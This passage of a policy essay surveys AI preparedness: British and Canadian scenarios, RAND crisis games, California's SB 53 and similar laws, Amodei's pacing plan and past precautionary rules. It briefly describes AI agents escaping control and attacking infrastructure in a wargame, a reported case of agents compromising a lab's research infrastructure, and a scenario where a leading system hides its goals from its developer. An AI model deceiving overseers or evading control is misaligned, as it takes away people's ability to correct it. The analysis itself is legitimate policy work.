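The British scores show only that displacement is higher in one future than in another, so a finance ministry can't use them to work out how many places to pay for. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers for the United States, using a model published by Anthropic's research institute. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In a country with 30 million workers, half of them in cognitive jobs, the modest scenario would add about 30,000 people to the unemployed, while the extreme one would leave nearly 3 million cognitive workers without a job. No fixed budget suits both scenarios, which is a good reason to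 let the scheme's size depend on what happens.

Preparing for only the most dramatic future could also backfire. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if governments or employers assume permanent automation is imminent, training and career pipelines could collapse and leave too few people to do essential work. In the Slow Burn scenario, for example, it would be a mistake to steer everyone away from cybersecurity on the assumption that AI would soon do it all.

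### Canada's stories and RAND's games

Canada's government takes a looser approach. *Foresight on AI*, by the government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, offers four scenarios based on research and conversations with officials and AI experts. The scenarios, "AI everywhere all at once", "Wired for connection", "Algorithms in the shadows" and "Automation's ripples and riptides", contain comics, short stories and invented documents, some of them dated 2035. In one comic, landlords keep rejecting a woman who has good credit and pays her rent on time. Her current landlord's AI has marked her down because her brother comes at night to look after her son, and it shares the record with other landlords.

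Unlike the British scenarios, which start from what AI can do, these start from what it is like to live with. In "Algorithms in the shadows", most of the harm comes from unreliable AI that institutions have adopted anyway, so the scenario would be worth planning for even if AI hardly improved. However, a comic can't easily show that a policy would fail. Policy Horizons gives no scores and says it offers no specific policy guidance. The stories are better for noticing a problem, such as who must correct a mistake that spreads from one landlord to the next, than for choosing between solutions. Canadian officials have also tried something more structured. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, ran with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025.

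In RAND's "Day After AGI" games, players practise responding to a crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the US government needs this practice. They think the effects of AGI are so uncertain that the government will probably deal with them mainly by responding to crises, rather than through rules made in advance. The games last two hours and require no preparation. Between ten and 16 players, often in the roles of the president's senior security advisers, face an emergency set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players recommend a response, learn how the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and then recommend another.

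RAND ran the Robot Insurgency game four times. It begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and that these agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories. The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't treat China as an enemy and a partner at the same time, so they wanted the government to invest in identifying attackers quickly. They also listed measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

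Another game shows that the argument over the meaning of AGI has practical consequences. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks for government support. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. A government could prepare for such a request now by deciding which tests it would run on the company's system and who would run them.

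The largest of these reports, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and that existing safety nets might not cope. This fits what happened to the retraining scheme in Transformation Economy. But RAND designed the games around an economic crisis caused by AI, so they are not evidence that one will happen.

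The choice of players also matters. Smith and colleagues report that 33 of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency games were analysts from RAND or other organizations, and only 17 were current or former government officials. The work's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of research on AI risk. RAND states that donors do not influence its findings, but their funding may well affect which crises it can afford to study.

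### Do the exercises change decisions?

There is little evidence that governments act on these scenarios. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government used its first set to stress-test policies, and that there is regular demand for the scenarios. It describes one case in detail, in which the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the new set. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, then used its analysis of the transcripts to improve its scenarios. The office doesn't report any budget, rule or plan that changed as a result.

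The health department treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption, because it thought the question for health care was "not whether advanced AI will exist" but how Britain would use it. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. This saves time, and Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy don't require anything like superintelligence. But the department can no longer use the scenarios to identify plans that would waste money if AI progress slowed, which is one of the most useful things scenarios are for.

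Girven, who works on RAND's games, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The reports list capabilities that players wished they had. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) includes requests for better biological surveillance and early warning. These requests are not decisions, though, and players who have just spent two hours failing to stop a simulated virus are likely to want more surveillance.

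The exercises may still be worth doing, because they take so little of the players' time. Together, the players in those 52 games spent about as much time as one full-time official works in a year, not counting the time needed to design and run the games. If one game in fifty led an agency to fix a flaw in its emergency plan, the players' time would probably have been well spent.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether a game changes how agencies prepare. Before the game, each agency could write down what it would do in the first day of an AI crisis, whom it would call and what it was spending on preparation. Researchers could ask the same questions a year later. Half of the agencies could play this year and the other half next year, so that researchers could compare those that had played with those that had not.

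### California's SB 53

California has passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, SB 53. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. He had vetoed SB 1047 exactly a year before the signing. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) shows how legislators can write about dangers that may never materialize. Its opening findings use conditional language, expressing concern that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They add that smaller companies' models may become dangerous in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law gives no dates for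 these dangers and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

The central definition is much more concrete. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
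- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A company can check an incident against this list without a view on when AGI will arrive. But the words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually, so even the mass unemployment in Transformation Economy would not count. The word "foreseeable" also excludes surprises, and Kolt and colleagues made the same objection to the EU's AI Act.

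The law covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, or starts training one with the intention of using that many. A developer is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These thresholds are fixed, so the law has the weakness that critics found in SB 1047. It would not cover a small company that built a dangerous model with less computing power, as the legislature more or less admits in its findings.

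Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what they do if it is, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased model weights. They must review the framework every year and, normally every three months, send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. These summaries are valuable because the most capable systems may exist inside a company for months before anyone outside hears of them.

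Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review these reports. The law also protects employees who reveal a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if their company has broken no law. This is close to what Winter and Bullock proposed.

The definition of an incident excludes some near misses. If a model escapes its developer's control, the company must report the escape when it causes death or injury. A harmless escape counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in doing so showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it isn't clear that this would meet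 all three conditions. Near misses are among the best evidence a regulator can get before a disaster, and aviation regulators have collected reports of them for decades. A broader duty to report them would place little burden on companies.

California's SB 53 lets companies set their own danger thresholds and gives the state no power to stop a release. If AI stalled, the law would have imposed some paperwork on a few rich companies. If AI kept advancing, the state would know more because of the law, but would need another one to act on most of what it learned.

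### New York, Illinois and the European Union

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and two have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that it covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

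The bill New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 set a higher threshold for harm. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through an AI system's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53.

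Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require such audits. They address a basic weakness of the California approach: a company can publish an excellent framework and ignore it. But an audit's quality depends on the auditor's access and skill, and few people can test frontier models.

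Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the act. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. SB 53's list does not include harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose, which partly addresses the problem of outcomes that nobody has listed.

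The code doesn't assume an arrival date, but unlike SB 53, it asks each signatory to estimate when it will have built a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. A company may answer with a range or a probability distribution and must explain its assumptions. Companies know their own plans best, but they have reasons to skew their estimates, since investors like to hear that a breakthrough is near and regulators may not. An agency could compare old estimates with what happened to learn how far to trust each company.

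The dates in these laws are when companies must start to comply. Illinois, for example, will require audits in 2028 whether AI progress has stalled or sped up by then.

### Amodei's plan and a six-week delay

The most detailed proposal for stronger American law comes from Anthropic, which the law would regulate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

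The waiting period is a well-designed hedge in that it applies only when somebody has built a much stronger model, so it would impose no burden if progress stalled. If progress continues, two or three months might be enough for outside testers to find a serious flaw, but only if they already have the staff, the access and the authority to do something about it. The power to block training is a bigger step than anything in SB 53. It would do little harm while nobody used it, but officials who did use it would need good evidence about a model that did not yet exist.

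Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's goals match what people intend). People rarely try to estimate how much a precaution achieves, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled this delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). They concluded that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

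That is about one day gained for every two or three weeks of delay. The gap is plausible because other companies are still training their models and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project is also unlikely to understate the value of delay, since *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the group, recommends that the American and Chinese governments together postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two pieces of work suggest that one company acting alone can gain days, while the two leading governments might gain years if they could agree.

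The estimate comes from a model and could be wrong, but the expected-loss calculation requires a figure like this, and public arguments about AI usually lack one. Two or three days would hardly help a hospital that needs three months to repair its computers, so the delay is nearly useless as a way of giving the world more time. But the forecast covers only that benefit. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and if six weeks of work prevented the theft of the new model's weights, that could matter far more than the days gained. Somebody would have to estimate that benefit separately, starting with what the company fixed.

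### The Manchester Compact

Britain publishes scenarios without saying which is likely, but on November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British law on AI.

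The compact has no agreed text, so nobody can say which companies it would affect or what would break it. Officials could still test the idea against their own government's scenarios while they draft it. In the Augmented Growth scenario, America's allies already have something similar, in the form of shared safety standards. Severe misuse is mostly under control there, but the remaining worry is that some countries are secretly cheating, so the compact would need a way to check compliance.

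Open Frontier is harder, because companies and criminals everywhere can run powerful models they have downloaded, and an agreement between governments doesn't bind them. Take-Off is harder still, because the leading system hides its goals so well that incidents look isolated and repairs seem to work. Its developer could honestly disclose everything it knew and still report that people were in control. Since a disclosure rule would miss this, the independent checks would have to include tests for whether a model is deceiving its developer, and the governments that signed would need to agree beforehand on what to do if one was.

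## How did earlier rules made in advance turn out?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, so it is too early to judge them. People debating whether to act in advance instead use examples from other technologies. Supporters cite the biologists who paused some genetic engineering in 1974, the treaty against blinding lasers, and the current effort to prevent anyone from making mirror-image bacteria. Critics cite a 1992 law on home taping, American controls on encryption, and the regulation of nuclear power.

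### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist, was working with a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that those genes might get into *E. coli*, the bacterium laboratories use most, which also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he put the work on hold. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* adds that many people in the field were biochemists who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' safety measures.

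In July 1974 Berg and others published an open letter asking scientists to pause certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the danger. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the letter covered only two types. One gave bacteria a kind of drug resistance that their species did not already have. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

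About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of them concluded that recombinant DNA research should go ahead under strict guidelines. They also agreed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes as one of the meeting's two basic principles.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the idea into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, and a level of biological containment. For riskier work, researchers had to use *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

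Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The guidelines allowed for amendments, and NIH relaxed them in 1978 and again in the early 1980s. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the pause slowed progress only briefly. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, so the rules can't have held the field back very much.

Critics could fairly reply that precautions against a minimal danger added little safety. Berg, who is not a neutral judge, thinks the caution helped the technology succeed, partly by reassuring the public. Federal, state and local politicians proposed legal controls at the time, and none became law. If the scientists' own rules prevented a harsher statute, they were well worth having, but nobody can check whether they did.

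### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind a soldier. Campaigners feared that these weapons would become cheap and common and leave many people incurably blind. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The protocol forbids countries to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. More than 100 countries have joined, and no army is known to have blinded soldiers with such weapons on a large scale.

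The ban on blinding lasers required armies to give up very little. They kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, because the protocol doesn't cover blindness that is a side effect of legitimate use. They also may not have much wanted the weapon they gave up, since smoke and fog block a laser, and a soldier who can see the enemy well enough to blind them can usually shoot them. The ban is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that rules made in advance can work.

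### Mirror bacteria

The effort to prevent mirror bacteria is the closest current parallel to preparing for advanced AI, because these bacteria don't exist and may never. Natural life almost always uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, while a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from their mirror images. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it, leaving people, animals and plants open to lethal infections. Most antibiotics would not work on it either. WHO reports an estimate that the ability to make one is probably at least a decade away.

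In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Much has followed, though little of it is binding:

- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.
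- An American and a Chinese arms-control organization jointly stated that "such organisms should never be created", as GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports.
- An international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is still developing its recommendations (Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*).

The firmest step so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, which bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Stopping privately funded work would take a new law. As of September, no government had passed a law against such research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American policy.

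A ban on making mirror bacteria would give up very little. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without the bacteria. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while the bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful. The UK government's *Mirror life* draws the same distinction so that regulation doesn't stifle useful research.

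It is harder to decide how early to draw the line on research that could lead to mirror bacteria. Many scientists would watch for a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that cells use to build proteins. Some would forbid making one, while others want to use it to make drugs. Oehm argues that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", since a small breach would then put the world at risk. But an earlier line would cover more research that somebody wants to do.

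Some scientists also doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks there is little evidence that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems, and points out that several common antibiotics should still work on them. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, is among those who consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. At a meeting described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, 27% of participants wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% did not, and the rest were unsure, but 80% said governments should already be considering regulation.

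Besides mirror organisms, the American policy bars funding for research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of several broadly worded ways. This broader ban has drawn nearly all the complaints described here. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as saying that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. 虎嗅网 reports that forty projects the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy could prove either too loose or too strict.

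### Home taping and encryption

Record companies in the late 1980s feared digital tape recorders, which could make perfect copies of copies. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required the recorders to include a system that let people copy a CD but not copy the copy. It also put a royalty on recorders and blank media. Then people began copying music on personal computers, which the act didn't cover because recording music wasn't the computers' main purpose. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the act didn't cover a portable MP3 player either.

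Winter and Bullock, who cite the act in their case for radical optionality, call it mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has worked out better. The act is an excellent example of failed prediction but a poor example of harm, since the royalties were small and it also protected people who taped music at home from being sued. Congress was also regulating a technology that already existed, since digital tape recorders were on sale, but it failed to foresee the next machine.

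Encryption controls did more damage. The US government feared that strong encryption would stop its investigators and spies from reading the messages of criminals and foreign governments, so it restricted exports of encryption software as it did weapons. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by trying values on borrowed computers. A 128-bit key has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

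The government also proposed requiring backdoors that would always let it read private messages, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recount this as a warning about extraordinary powers. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

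Some of the harm continued after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which programmers had never removed. The known harm is considerable. The controls may also have let intelligence agencies read important messages, but those agencies have little reason to tell anyone, so the benefits are mostly secret. Even so, the controls could never have kept encryption from a determined criminal, since protesters could print a working encryption program on a T-shirt.

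### Nuclear power

The United States created a licensing system for private reactors in 1954, three years before its first full-scale nuclear power station opened. The fear was an accident that would spread radioactive material over a wide area. Critics mostly object to later requirements, especially those that regulators added in the 1970s for plants already under construction, which forced some builders to redo finished work.

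Winter and Bullock set out the critics' case at its strongest. They write that regulation, by making nuclear power too expensive, has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. If lighter rules had led to 25 more large reactors, each replacing coal for 40 years, they would have saved about 200,000 lives. This rough calculation assumes that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, a commonly used estimate, and that a large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year.

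The critics' figure is therefore possible, but it depends on how many reactors the rules really prevented and what replaced them. American utilities cancelled more than 100 orders, partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and borrowing became expensive. If lighter rules would have saved only five plants, the rules led to 40,000 deaths if coal replaced those plants, or about 5,000 if gas did. Any serious accident that the rules prevented would lower these numbers further. It is reasonable to believe that over-regulation of nuclear power led to deaths, but the number could lie anywhere within a very wide range.

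Nuclear weapons plainly required some new law, since, as Winter and Bullock point out, hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy them. But controlling their spread has been enormously expensive, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that it has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think these controls were partly enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI.

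### Why the record is hard to read

If no harm occurs under a rule, the rule may have worked or the danger may have been imaginary. Suppose scientists think there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody regulates it, there is a 90% chance of visible harm within ten years. After ten harmless years without a rule, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 2%. If a rule would prevent the harm in nine out of ten such cases, the chance after ten harmless years with the rule is still between 18% and 19%.

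The better a precaution works, the less we can learn from the absence of harm about whether it was needed. The Asilomar guidelines partly avoided this problem by letting biologists do most of the feared experiments under containment and observe the results. The ban on blinding lasers produces no such evidence. Researchers on mirror life are trying an approach between these two. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, without anyone making one.

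The choice of cases is also a problem. Advocates remember the rules that support their argument, and almost everyone forgets the ones that did a little good or a little harm. Both sides can use some cases, such as Asilomar, which can illustrate either responsible caution or an overblown scare. The rules on encryption and digital tape don't quite count as rules for future technology, because both technologies existed when the government acted and only the feared harm was in the future. A fairer test would list every rule of this kind from a given period and have people rate the results without knowing which side usually cites each rule.

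Even then, somebody would have to guess what would have happened otherwise. In the nuclear example, two defensible guesses about the number and type of power stations replaced gave answers that differed by a factor of forty. Historians can narrow such guesses by comparing countries with different rules, but those countries also differ in fuel prices, politics and builders.

### What the better cases had in common

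With those cautions, the six cases can be compared on four features. The ratings are rough.

| Case | Target | Benefits lost | Expert support | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two types of experiment, then graded rules | Few | Strong, not unanimous | Built in |
| Blinding lasers | Very narrow | Almost none | Fairly strong | Periodic treaty conferences |
| Mirror bacteria | Narrow for organisms, disputed for ribosomes | Few so far | Broad, with dissent | Proposed bans depend on the evidence |
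| Home taping | Narrow, but tied to a type of machine | Few | Mixed | Needed a new law |
| Encryption | Broad | Many | Weak among cryptographers | Courts and presidents intervened |
| Nuclear power | A whole industry | Disputed | Divided | Frequent, but mostly made the rules stricter |

Six cases that advocates chose can't prove that these features cause success. But each feature makes sense for other reasons, and some of the features apply to AI much more than others.

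A narrow rule helps if it targets the harm. The home-taping act was also narrow, but it described one type of machine, and people switched to another. The laser protocol describes what a weapon is designed to do to a human eye, so a new kind of laser doesn't make it obsolete. In a panel discussion reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines on mirror biology instead of sweeping frameworks meant to anticipate every danger.

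Narrow bans are harder to write for a general-purpose technology. A ban on deliberately training a model to design lethal viruses would be narrow and would prevent little that people value, but a ban on any model that could learn to do so might cover most of the best models. American legislators faced a similar choice in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, when the first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime, so it did not cover chemistry teachers doing their jobs.

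Of the features these earlier cases shared, the small loss of benefits applies least to AI. Weapons that blind soldiers offered little profit, and hardly anyone has a use for mirror bacteria that mirror molecules wouldn't serve. AI is much more like encryption, because the same product can serve a bank or a criminal. Companies also expect to earn a great deal from more capable models, so they will resist a prohibition and look for ways around it. This is another reason to begin with testing and reporting, which leave the product on the market.

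Expert support for earlier rules carries over to AI only in part. At Asilomar, the people asking for restraint would have to practise it themselves, and they were few enough to meet at one conference. Some AI researchers and company heads also ask for restraint, but experts disagree widely about the danger, and companies that slow down may lose customers to those that don't. NIH paid for the vast majority of the research, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. The new American policy on mirror organisms also relies on withholding funding. AI regulators lack this power because leading AI companies mostly raise their money elsewhere.

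Built-in review transfers best to AI, because legislators can add an expiry date or a duty to revise to almost any rule. It is also a practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma. But NIH could loosen its guidelines with some confidence because *E. coli* had changed little between 1975 and 1980. AI models change much faster, so regulators would have to review AI rules frequently, use tests of current models, and be as ready to tighten the rules as to relax them.

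## Can planning for hypothetical AI do harm?

Frequent reviews of AI rules would take up a lot of officials' time, and some critics think governments should spend no time on systems that don't exist. They object to the planning itself, whatever rules it produces. Some think it leads people to treat guesses as facts, or draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Others suspect that it mainly helps AI companies, or that it could speed up the arrival of the systems it is meant to guard against.

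### How the "if" gets lost

In the early 2000s, ethicists debated who should have access to brain implants and anti-ageing treatments that nobody knew how to make. In *If and Then*, the philosopher of science Nordmann (2007) criticised these debates for gradually coming to treat an improbable future as inevitable. A typical argument started with "if we could stop ageing" and ended with "then we must decide now who gets the treatment". Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource and thought these debates wasted it.

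Trend lines make this mistake easier to make. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using signals from their brains. The devices had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and according to the minutes, similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought there was no such trend to extend. The forecast was too early, but it wasn't absurd. In 2023 two research teams reported implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

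Nordmann was just as dismissive about AI. Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI relied on a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is no reason to take it seriously. His logic was sound, but it didn't justify ignoring human-level AI. The expert forecasts from spring 2026 imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, on a strict definition.

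Nordmann did allow ethicists to examine a vision of the future if somebody was already funding research based on it. Advanced AI meets that condition, because several companies are openly spending money to build it. According to *From Nano to Quantum*, Nordmann and a colleague, Arie Rip, later called for a "reality check" on such promises before any ethical debate. Officials can check the promises made about AI against results such as those on the Remote Labor Index.

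The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. Roache thought ethicists should concentrate on the problems where they can do the most good, which aren't always the most current or most likely ones. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is improbable.

This is the expected-loss argument again, and it is a good answer to the objection that preparation is wasteful. It doesn't help when people forget that the event is uncertain, because they are then in effect treating its probability as 100%. If the true probability is 10%, a safeguard will look ten times as valuable as it is. A trigger helps to avoid this mistake, because the law then says that the rule applies only if a specified condition is met.

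### Lazar's technological horizon

In 2025 another philosopher, Seth Lazar, proposed a limit on how far ahead ethicists should look. Lazar's "technological horizon" covers the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about today's AI and society. Within it, ethicists would ask what hazards and opportunities a plausible extension of current systems would create if companies released it into the world as it is, without trying to predict how everything will turn out. For instance, a few large technology firms already control the platforms that most people use, so AI agents that act on people's behalf could give those firms even more power, although other things might prevent it.

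Lazar thinks anticipation is especially worthwhile under four conditions:

- The technology is progressing rapidly.
- The gap between a discovery and its widespread use could be short.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People can do something in advance to influence which outcome they get.

Lazar considers the second condition contentious for AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect new methods to take a long time to become useful products. Lazar replies that billions of people already use software that can receive a new model in an ordinary update. Both views could be right, since a company can update a chatbot overnight but a hospital may need years to reorganise its work around one.

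Lazar cites research on discrimination by machine learning systems as an example of success. The harm so far has been smaller than readers of that research might have feared, and Lazar gives much of the credit to the researchers who warned about it and proposed remedies. They may deserve it, but, as with the Asilomar guidelines, the danger may also have been smaller than it seemed.

Lazar is less sure about transformative AI. Lazar writes that looking beyond the horizon is probably a bad strategy in general, because such speculation rarely supports a specific action and better evidence will later make it redundant. Whether transformative AI lies beyond the horizon depends on whether it will resemble the systems people work with now and whether the rest of the world will look much as it does today when it arrives. Lazar thinks both are probably true, but accepts that reasonable experts disagree.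 If neither is true, Lazar considers this kind of planning neither feasible nor urgent.

A transformative system built in 2029 would probably come from one of today's leading companies and use methods that researchers would recognize. One built in 2055 might come from a company that doesn't exist yet, in a country with different laws. So a detailed emergency plan that names companies, data centres and phone numbers makes sense only for the next few years. The ability to test unfamiliar systems should stay useful for longer.

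Governments can also plan without a forecast, by taking a company's stated goal and asking what would follow if the company achieved it. Lazar would ask a company that says it is building "safe" superintelligence how the public would control such a system, since it could be safe and still take decisions away from voters. If the company has no answer, that is worth knowing even if it never builds the system.

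### Does it distract from present harms?

Many critics say that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from biased algorithms, fraud and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The article adds that focusing on immediate harms doesn't do justice to the global South either, and mentions misinformation in Kenya that predates today's chatbots.

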